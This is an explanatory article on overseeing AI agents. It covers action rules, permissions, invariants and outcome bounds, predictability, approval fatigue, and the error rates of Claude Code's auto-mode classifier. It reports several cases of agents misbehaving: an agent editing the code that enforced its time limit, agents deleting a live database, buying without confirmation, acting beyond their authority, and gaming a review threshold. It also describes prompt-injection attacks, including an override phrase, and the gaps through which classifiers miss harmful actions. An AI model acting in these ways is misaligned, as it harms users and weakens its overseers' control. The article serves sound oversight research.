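# Overseeing Unpredictable AI Agents by Outcomes Rather Than Actions

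## What can an overseer specify?

An AI agent is an AI model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. Companies use agents to write software, run cloud systems, answer customers and move money. An agent's overseer is whoever is responsible for it and has to decide what it may and may not do. The overseer can approve or forbid individual actions, restrict what the agent has access to, name conditions that must hold at all times, or set a limit on the harm that results. These specifications require different information, and they fail in different ways when an agent does a task in a way nobody foresaw.

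### Agents, tools and checks

Marc Brooker points out in *Agent Safety is a Box* that a model on its own only produces output, and that effects come from its tools. A tool call is a structured request, such as to run a command or send a payment, that ordinary software executes. The software returns the result to the model, which chooses the next call, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on turns. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three parts of an agent: the model, its tools, and the written instructions the model receives with the task.

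When a customer tells a shop's customer-service agent that a pair of headphones arrived broken, the agent might look up the order, read the shop's refund policy, call the refund tool with an order number and an amount, and reply. That sequence of actions is the agent's trace. Agent-C, a monitoring system introduced in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), stores a trace as a list of each call's inputs, its outputs and the state of the tool. State means the condition, at a given moment, of the systems the agent acts on, which here are the shop's records of orders, payments and refunds. Traces grow quickly. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

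A gate is a check outside the agent that allows, blocks or changes a tool call before it takes effect. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define theirs as a function of the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current contents of the database. The function returns "allow" or "reject", and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. If it rejects a call, the tool does not run, and the agent receives a reason and can try something else.

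Some questions can't be reduced to such a function. Simple arithmetic shows whether a refund exceeds the price of the headphones, but deciding whether they really arrived broken takes a judge, either a person or a model, and judges sometimes err. OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of a nuanced decision that suits an agent better than a rulebook, so the overseer's check on such a decision may need judgement too.

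Two numbers describe how often a check goes wrong. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Fixed rules have error rates as well, because a programmer can encode a policy badly. When Reddy and colleagues audited their gates, one had blocked 161 calls and been right every time, while only 5% of another's blocks were right. (That measure, precision, concerns the calls that a gate blocked. It gives no information about misses.)

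Checks on agents also have to account for prompt injection, in which someone plants text in what an agent reads to redirect it from its user's task. OpenAI's example is a message that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000. Crude attempts like this are easy to spot. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case that is harder to spot, in which an instruction hidden in an email or web page leads to a harmful sequence of tool calls, each ordinary by itself. It cites multi-step attacks of this kind that succeed more than 90% of the time.

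### Four kinds of specification

Suppose the shop's owner wants the agent to handle refunds without giving the shop's money away.

An action rule judges each proposed action. In its strictest form, a person approves every refund before it is paid. OpenAI recommends human oversight for large refunds, at least until the developer has reason to be confident in the agent. Software can also apply the rule. Brooker's sample policy lets a refund agent call the refund tool only for amounts under $500. Some action rules also check the trace, but only to decide whether the next step may go ahead. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a rule that blocks a high-risk agent's external actions unless the trace already contains a human approval.

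A permission determines what the agent can access or invoke directly. The owner lets the agent call the refund tool and no other payment tool. Kaptein and colleagues write access control as a function that returns 0 (no violation) for every type of action on the agent's allowed list and 1 for everything else. The result doesn't depend on the amount or on the agent's earlier actions. This permission therefore lets the agent refund $5 or $5,000, but not pay a supplier's invoice directly. Permission is narrower than authority, which covers every effect an agent can cause, including through other programs and people.

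An invariant is a condition on the state of a system that must hold at every moment, whatever the agent does. In the shop, one invariant is that refunds on an order never exceed the price paid. If the order cost p and the refunds so far are r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, then r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ p. Brooker's $500 rule doesn't guarantee this, because two refunds of $400 on a $450 order each pass the rule but together break the invariant.

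Payment companies already enforce this invariant. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a merchant can issue several refunds against one charge, but they cannot total more than the original charge and can go only to the original payment method. The page also warns that if a customer paid by bank debit and their bank opens a dispute while the merchant is issuing a refund, the customer may receive two credits. This can happen without breaking Stripe's limit on refunds, because an invariant covers only what the enforcing system can read.

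An outcome bound limits the results of the agent's work. The owner requires that unjustified refunds stay below 1% of monthly sales. A bad refund counts toward that limit whether it came from a prompt injection, a misread receipt or a persuasive liar. The limit is demanding by retail standards. US retailers expected customers to return 15.8% of 2025 sales, according to Chain Store Age's *NRF* (2025), and 9% of returns are fraudulent, according to Retail Insight Network. If fraudulent returns are of average value, they amount to about 1.4% of sales.

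Card networks hold merchants to bounds of this type. Each month, Visa (2025) divides a merchant's total fraud reports and disputes by its number of settled transactions, without considering how the merchant does business. In the United States, Canada, the European Union and Asia-Pacific, a merchant with at least 1,500 such cases counted as "excessive" at a ratio of 2.2%, a threshold that Visa lowered to 1.5% from April 2026.

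The shop's bound on "unjustified" refunds still depends on someone to judge which refunds customers did not deserve. The owner could avoid that by capping all refunds at 1% of sales, which takes only arithmetic, but with returns near 15.8% of sales, the shop would have to turn away most honest customers.

A bound on results also doesn't restrict how the agent gets them. Passi and Singh report a case from a biology laboratory where an agent had to average the walking speeds of a group of fruit flies. It used one fly as a stand-in for the whole group, and by chance the answer fell within tolerance, so a check of the output alone would have passed it. Similarly, a refund agent that never looks at the evidence would meet its bound for March if it happened to pay the right customers that month.

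The information that an overseer needs for each specification looks like this:

| Kind | In the refund example | About the agent | About the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action rule | A person approves every refund | Each proposed refund before it takes effect, sometimes the earlier trace | The facts that make this refund right or wrong |
| Permission | The refund tool and no other payment tool | Its identity and the full list of its tools | What each tool can do |
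| Invariant | Refunds on an order never exceed the price paid | Nothing about its plans, but every route by which it can issue a refund | An accurate, current record of prices and refunds |
| Outcome bound | Unjustified refunds below 1% of monthly sales | Nothing, unless the overseer wants to trace a cause | Total sales, and a judgement of which refunds were unjustified |

An agent that never issues a refund satisfies all four. Kaptein and colleagues account for this problem in their formal objective, which is to maximise the useful work of all an organisation's agents while keeping the expected number of rule-breaking tasks below a budget B. Blocking every task meets the budget but yields no work. An overseer therefore also needs to test whether the job got done. *Soteria* (2026), a system for planning and checking an agent's tool calls, counts a run as successful only if every call satisfies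 its contract, the sequence of calls follows the rules set for it, and the environment ends up as the user intended.

### What a specification mentions and where the check sits

To keep refunds within the price paid, a gate can add each proposed refund to the earlier ones on the same order and reject the call if the total exceeds that price. The gate blocks a single action, as it would to enforce an action rule. But unlike the $500 rule, which covers only calls to the refund tool, the invariant refers to orders, prices and refunds without naming a tool. It therefore still applies if the shop later lets the agent return money another way, such as by bank transfer, although the owner has to put a gate on the new route to enforce it.

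Reddy and colleagues built gates that combined different kinds of conditions. They tested them on a simulated airline desk whose tools carried out any well-formed request, including requests that the airline's policy forbade. One gate blocked any change to the number of passengers on a booking, which is a condition on the state. Another required the agent to read a record before writing to it, which is a condition on the trace. Without gates, 78% of the failures with GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, left the database wrong with no error message. Four gates together raised its share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%, and nearly all of the gain came from the gate that checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. GPT-5.2's share rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a test of the same size, but the researchers repeated only the GPT-4o mini test. Gates added little in a simulated shop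 whose tools already enforced the policy, as Stripe's refund function does.

Outcome bounds and action rules can share machinery as well. The budget B of Kaptein and colleagues is a limit on results across a whole fleet of agents, yet their proposed system keeps to it by scoring each step beforehand for the chance that it violates some policy. (Theirs is a conceptual paper, without experiments.)

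### When the check happens

An overseer also chooses when to check. A check before an act can prevent it, but Kaptein and colleagues stress that a later check can only detect and record it. A later check may still be all an organisation has when its agent runs on another company's servers and that company supplies only logs. Checks can also run during the work. By default, OpenAI's software for building agents runs guardrails while the agent proceeds, and raises an error if one finds a breach. Passi and Singh divide human oversight into steering (setting limits and giving guidance before a run), monitoring while the agent works, and auditing after it finishes.

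An overseer can check most specifications at more than one of these times. A manager can approve refunds one by one or review a sample on Friday. The shop can enforce its invariant at a gate, or compare refunds with prices every night and follow up on discrepancies. The owner can confirm that a monthly bound held only at the end of the month, but can track a running total and suspend the refund tool before then. A late check is more useful when someone can still correct the problem. Banks sometimes catch a fraudulent transfer in time to reverse it, but nobody can make a leaked customer list private again.

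### The case for limits outside the agent

Brooker, who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, argues that it is not enough for the shop's owner to write "never refund more than the price paid" into the agent's instructions. People use agents because they are flexible and can get around obstacles that would stop a fixed program. A limit inside the agent works against that flexibility, and it is hard to guarantee anything by constraining what a model can think. Instructions and training raise the success rate, but for safety Brooker wants a "strong, deterministic, exact" layer outside the agent. The agent runs in an isolated environment whose only opening is a gateway, which applies the policy to every tool call. If the policy allows one refund per order, at no more than the purchase price, the owner can work out the largest possible loss without knowing about the latest prompt injection.

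The main concern is what agents do when no attacker is involved. In *Music To Build Agents By* (2026), Brooker compares agents to the enchanted broom in Goethe's poem, which keeps fetching water after the basin is full. He expects limits to matter more as models take on longer problems. Passi and Singh recount a small example from 2024, when experiments run by Sakana AI's research agent exceeded a time limit. The agent tried to edit the code that set the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

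*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu et al., 2026) tested one way an internal limit can fail. Long tasks can produce more text than a model can take in, so the surrounding software replaces older material with a summary. In simulated office and engineering tasks with no attacker, agents took unauthorised actions in 87% of runs when the summary left out the limits on their authority, and in none when it kept them. There were also no violations when the environment offered no unauthorised action to take. These results support Brooker's view that instructions are fragile, since a gate does not depend on what the agent's summary contains. They also show that agents followed their instructions as long as they could still read them, at least in a simulation without an attacker.

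Brooker's argument applies only to what a fixed rule can decide. The gateway can cap a refund at the purchase price, but it cannot check whether the headphones were broken. It also controls only the calls that pass through it. Kaptein and colleagues caution that an agent able to write and run code might bypass the check by calling a tool directly. Brooker's design blocks every other network connection to prevent this.

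### Oversight and control

Regulators often ask for "human oversight" of AI without saying which of these arrangements would count. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, two ideas that the phrase tends to conflate. Control, such as the gate on the refund tool, acts at the operational level, before or during operation, to prevent failures. Oversight, such as the manager's Friday review, acts after the event or at the level of policy and governance to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives to avoid future ones.

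Whether a person oversees a system or is part of its control can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector who rejects faulty products. The inspector oversees the line and corrects its results if the two are considered separate, but is a component of control if they are considered one larger system. A clerk who approves refunds fits either description, and Manheim and Homewood ask the organisation to state which risk the clerk is there to address and how the arrangement could fail. It could fail, for instance, if the clerk clicks "approve" without exercising any judgement.

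They also argue that oversight can prevent harm only through control. An audit might reveal that customers can talk the agent into refunds they are not owed, but the losses continue until someone changes a gate, a permission or the agent itself. Visa's monthly ratio depends on control in the same way. According to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a support page of the payment processor Checkout.com, a merchant that repeatedly exceeds the threshold faces a fee of $8 for each dispute or fraud report. Visa also requires the merchant to introduce measures to reduce the risk, and these have to act on individual payments.

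## Are a capable agent's results easier to predict than its actions?

Anyone who writes rules about an agent's actions has to anticipate those actions to some extent. This gets harder as agents become more capable, but their results may become easier to predict. The best-known argument for this comes from chess.

### Vinge's Principle

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess far better than its programmers. They could not have predicted its exact moves, because then they could have played just as well by making those moves themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states the general rule that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge,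 who tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story.

A reader objects in a comment on the Arbital page that a patient person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and arrive at every move. That is true in principle, but it would take far too long, and Arbital's claim is about prediction without a machine's help. An agent's overseer does have machines and could run a copy of the agent first to see what it does, but this works only if the original then does the same thing.

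Arbital calls the resulting state of mind Vingean uncertainty, in which we grow surer of the game's result as we grow less sure of the next move. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and we consider them equally likely. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits as H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which gives one bit for a fair coin flip. Our uncertainty about the next move is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. If we are 95% sure that Deep Blue will win, our uncertainty about the result is only about 0.29 bits.

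Part of that gap arises because "will it win?" has only two answers, so our uncertainty about it can't exceed one bit. Knowing how strong Deep Blue is reduces that uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.29. Over a 40-move game, our uncertainty about the sequence of moves could reach 173 bits while our uncertainty about the winner stayed at 0.29.

Now imagine a second player, RandomBlue, which chooses each move at random using the probabilities we assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. Our forecast of the next move from any position is therefore the same for both players, but we expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move we thought very unlikely, it has probably found something we missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

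This is possible because Deep Blue's choices depend on facts about the position that we can't work out. Suppose that on each of ten turns, two moves look equally good to us, but one loses the game. We give each move a probability of 50%. Deep Blue calculates far enough ahead to avoid the losing move every time, while RandomBlue has a 1 in 1,024 chance of avoiding all ten. With unlimited computing power, we would see which moves lose, and our forecasts for the two players would differ. Since we lack it, we learn little from a surprising move until we know which player made it. Likewise, a strange command from a coding agent could be a clever shortcut or a mistake.

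### What the argument assumes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) illustrates the conditions with a ride to the airport. A friend is driving you there through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you are confident that you will arrive. To be confident, you have to believe that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there and knows the city.

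The overseer of an AI agent knows what goal they assigned, but training may have given the agent a somewhat different one. If a shop's agent learned from customer ratings, the safest forecast is that it will please customers, including some by giving them refunds they aren't owed. A more capable agent would make that result more certain.

Even if a good driver has the right goal, you can predict only that you will reach the airport, not whether the driver will get a speeding fine or dent the car on the way. Nobody minds which of the many winning positions Deep Blue reaches in chess, but users of AI agents usually care what else happens besides the task getting done. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, recall that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's web agent Operator bought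 something without the user's confirmation. Nobody could have predicted either event from how often these agents finished their tasks.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay doubts that intelligence is what makes the result predictable. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and the number of guests. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat measures it and corrects errors. Deep Blue and the driver also adjust to whatever happens on the way. An agent that reasons brilliantly but never checks its work may produce results that are harder to predict than a thermostat's.

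### Four sources of unpredictability

Vinge's Principle concerns agents that are more capable than we are. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes the broader problem that people may be unable to foresee all the strategies open to an agent. This can happen even when the agent is less competent than a person overall, if it searches among options that people rarely consider. Many anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

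In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that people don't know, so people wouldn't recognise a winning plan even if they saw it. Arbital's example is an 11th-century householder who wants a cooler home. The householder would understand running river water over nearby surfaces, but doesn't know the physics needed to see from a sketch why an air conditioner works. An overseer in that position gains little from reading the agent's plan in advance.

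Agents are harder to predict in rich domains. In tic-tac-toe, a person who knows the basic strategy can always force a draw, even against a perfect player. Arbital adds that this holds only if the opponent can't act outside the game, for instance by turning its circuits into a radio to reach the internet and paying a bystander to punch the person. The example is deliberately far-fetched, but a computer playing a game is still part of the real world. Ordinary tools enlarge the domain quickly. An agent that makes ten calls with five tools can call them in about 9.8 million different sequences. With ten tools, there are 10 billion, before counting the inputs to each call. If one of the tools runs arbitrary code, no one can list all the possibilities.

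An agent can be unpredictable because it uses unfamiliar methods, but also because its behavior varies randomly between runs. A model normally picks each word by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same agent can act differently on the same task. Rabanser's team point out that some variation remains even with sampling turned off, because of rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and changes in the load on shared servers. An overseer can measure this variation by repeating a task. Repetition helps less with unfamiliar methods, since an agent may come up with one only in a new situation.

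Agents can also have abilities that nobody has measured. A shop owner who has only seen an agent look up orders and write polite emails might not know that it can find a security hole in the payment software. A security expert could consider the method ordinary. The owner misjudged the agent's skill, and broader tests would have corrected that.

Adaptation to the overseer is harder to test for, because the check itself changes the behaviour. Suppose a manager starts reviewing every refund above $500, and each review takes a day. An agent rewarded for quick resolutions might start offering many $490 refunds, and no data from before the reviews would predict this. Sakana AI's research agent adapted to a time limit in a similar way when it tried to edit the code that enforced it.

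### How consistent are agents between runs?

Rabanser's group at Princeton tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, whose questions require web browsing and file handling, and τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. They ran each task five times, took the share of successful runs, p̂, and computed (2p̂ − 1)². An agent that always succeeds at a task, or always fails, scores 1. An agent that succeeds in four of the five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. They then averaged these scores over all tasks.

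Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy. Models that could solve a task often solved it on some runs and failed on others. They tended to choose the same types of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.

Princeton's results page *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the model a success rate of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795. The consistency figure implies that roughly three quarters of the tasks ended the same way on every run. Someone who knew only the success rate would have 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether the model would succeed at the next task, almost as much as the 1 bit for a coin flip. Someone who had already watched the model attempt that task could usually predict the result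 much better.

A model can produce consistent results without being competent, though. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Claude 3 Haiku succeeded only 20.5% of the time but still scored 0.761 for consistency. Its results were nearly as repeatable as those of the much stronger GPT-5.2, mostly because it kept failing at the same tasks.

Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA also shows that repeatable steps and repeatable results can come apart. One agent scored 0.84 for the consistency of its outcomes and 0.61 for the order of its actions. Another scored 0.58 and 0.78. It followed a more regular path than the first agent and arrived at less regular results. (The two measures use different scales, so these numbers can't settle whether results are more predictable than actions in general.)

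Rabanser's team tested whether agents could judge their own results by asking them to rate their confidence after each task. Newer models had become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at telling which answers were wrong. The most accurate agent in the GAIA results got 79% of answers correct but scored 0.57 at telling which were wrong, where 0.5 is chance.

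Some variation in an agent's actions is harmless. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six older models 19 short office tasks and ran each task ten times. On a consistency scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the inputs to those tools scored 0.69. Runs were correct 90.2% of the time where the sequence was most stable and 61.2% where it was less stable. Variation in the inputs had no significant relation to success. Agents worded a search differently or wrote a date in another format and still completed the task. However, even the hard tasks took only about three calls on average, and variation in some inputs, such as the amount of a refund, would matter.

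### Do agents fail systematically?

Results are hardest to predict near the limit of what an agent can do. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports tests of two models from 2025 on increasingly long tasks. On embodied tasks, in which the agent acts through a body, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and finally 7%. The standard deviations over three runs were 6, 17, 23 and 6 percentage points, respectively. An observer could therefore predict success on the shortest tasks and failure on the longest with some confidence. For a more capable model, the tasks with the least predictable results should be longer.

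Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a test called Vending-Bench in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the model's working memory was. The survey also cites evidence that coding agents show measurable warning signs before they fail, which a monitor might be able to use.

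In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether errors are systematic or incoherent. They split error into squared bias, which comes from making the same mistake each time, and variance, which comes from inconsistency. For example, two agents should each refund $100. One always pays $120, so its squared bias is 400 and its variance is 0. The other pays $80 or $120 with equal probability, which is right on average, so its squared bias is 0 and its variance is 400. The total error is the same, but the share due to variance, which the researchers call error-incoherence, is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

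The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question in most tests, using Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could have explained this. To check, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but the longer attempts were substantially more incoherent.

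Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and a smaller share of their error on easy questions was incoherent. On the hardest questions that share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

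The researchers suggest that variance builds up over a long task unless something corrects it, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. In one experiment, they averaged several answers to the same question, and the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. An agent usually can't do this with actions such as emailing a customer, because the customer would receive every email.

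If an agent fails incoherently, its failures resemble RandomBlue's, and knowing its goal won't help predict them. This weakens the case that results are predictable, but less for totals than for single results. Over 1,000 refunds that should total $100,000, the agent that always pays $120 overspends by $20,000. The random agent's total will usually be within about $1,250 of the correct amount, even though every customer received the wrong refund. That estimate assumes the errors are independent and none is ruinous. The vending-machine meltdowns fit neither assumption well, since an agent that went off course tended to stay off course.

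Systematic failure still matters despite these findings. Incoherence is measured as a share of the error, so an agent can become more reliable overall while its remaining failures become more erratic. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers and, they believe, no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that where such a mismatch exists, systematic error will come to dominate as models improve.

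### Forecasts and guarantees

An overseer can avoid having to forecast an agent's behavior by requiring a condition that holds whatever the agent does. Suppose a shop owner relies instead on a forecast that the agent will probably keep refunds within the price paid. The owner needs evidence about the agent to support that forecast, and has to collect it again when the shop switches to a new model. If the forecast is right for 95% of orders, the owner should still expect about 50 excessive refunds in every 1,000 orders.

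A guarantee has a different form, such as "for every sequence of calls that the gate allows, refunds on an order never exceed the price paid." To prove this, the owner must know how the gate and the payment system work, but not what the agent plans to do. The guarantee holds whether the agent plays like Deep Blue or like RandomBlue. Arbital applies the same reasoning to an agent that must decide whether to approve the design of a smarter successor. The agent can't know exactly what the successor will observe, think or do, so its reasoning should refer to these only inside quantifiers (expressions such as "for every").

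The owner can't tell from the guarantee whether customers will get the refunds they deserve, so the owner still needs a forecast for that. The guarantee also doesn't cover ways of giving money away that the owner forgot to restrict, such as discount codes.

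## How well does approving actions one at a time work?

An overseer who approves each action as it comes up doesn't have to predict everything the agent will do. The best evidence on how well this works comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer and can ask for permission hundreds of times a day.

### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. When Claude instead asks them to approve a plan of what it intends to do, they reject it 39% of the time.

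A careful reviewer could also approve 97% of actions. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automated reviewer that approves about 99% of the requests it receives. It still blocked 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Users may also reject a safe plan just because they want a different design. Still, the 39% suggests that people use more judgement when reviewing a description of where the work is heading than when reviewing one command out of hundreds.

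Users' own accounts are better evidence of inattention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners about permission prompts. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read the prompts carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. Researchers call this loss of attention approval fatigue, and it also affects people who review code carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look. Reading the code afterwards doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

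Many users avoid some or all of the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Even new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

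Users who do read the prompts may learn little from them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

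### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

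The testers caught only 6 commands that the classifier missed, while the classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the drop could also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who click through prompts fastest may also be the most likely to reach the fiftieth.

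The study has other limits. Anthropic commissioned it to test its own product and published the result when it made that product the default. The codebase was artificial, so a bad command could not damage anything the testers owned, and some may have assumed it would do no serious harm to a test environment.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the classifier. However, users weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. A developer who works on a live database may choose manual approval for that reason, and would then have more opportunities for serious harm even if manual approval worked better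 than the classifier.

People did better in two independent studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each received 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests.

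One likely reason for the gap is how often reviewers should have refused. This was 39% of the actions in Yan's study and half of the requests in Hossain's, compared with a single planted prompt per session in Anthropic's. The tasks and participants differed too, so this is only a guess. If it is right, 13.6% is the more relevant figure for everyday coding, where most requests are harmless.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. A reviewer who gets five requests can read each one, but by the three-hundredth routine approval, the same person is inclined to approve without reading. Sending a reviewer more actions to approve can therefore make oversight less safe.

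Yan tested two ways to reduce the number of requests. One group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, and had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. For another group, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and referred the rest to the participant. The model flagged all seven cases of overreach, but participants approved 46% of them.

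### How Claude Code's classifier works

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a model instead of the user to decide whether to approve actions. It became the default on several plans in August 2026. By November 12 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026, in which many actions never reach the classifier. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run immediately, and so do commands that match a narrow rule the user has written. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests.

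The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier to approve a bad action, and removes tool results because they can contain prompt injections. But without tool results, the classifier has no way to check whether the agent looked up a name or made it up, such as when it tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job.

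The model then gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the model reviews the same material, reasoning step by step, and can reverse its verdict. If the block stands, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks for the user's input.

Anthropic measured the errors of each stage on three sets of actions:

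| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An agent's action is overeager when it is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic checks actions in two stages. Over 500 harmless actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 42, and both stages together about 2. Anthropic accepted missing more overeager actions in exchange for fewer interruptions. The check missed about nine of 52, or 17%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

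In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the agent might then try a force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier correctly classifies the force-push as destructive, but treats the user's request as permission without checking whether it covers damage on that scale. How much a vague request authorises is a matter of judgement, and every rewording of the classifier's instructions that Anthropic tried did more harm than good.

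### What outside tests found

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on this kind of ambiguity. They wrote 128 requests for routine work on software systems in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. On the 160 actions it judged, the classifier missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to their harder workload, and don't consider the two figures contradictory.

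More than a third of the agents' 253 changes never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing the files that recorded the system's state. The classifier therefore covered only some of the ways an agent could cause harm, though the agents weren't necessarily trying to evade it.

Anthropic has since improved auto mode using tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more context. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks included some that Anthropic hadn't seen, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples it had worked on. Auto mode's miss rate has ranged from 5.7% to 81% across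 tests, and an overseer can't apply any one of these figures to a new kind of work without further evidence.

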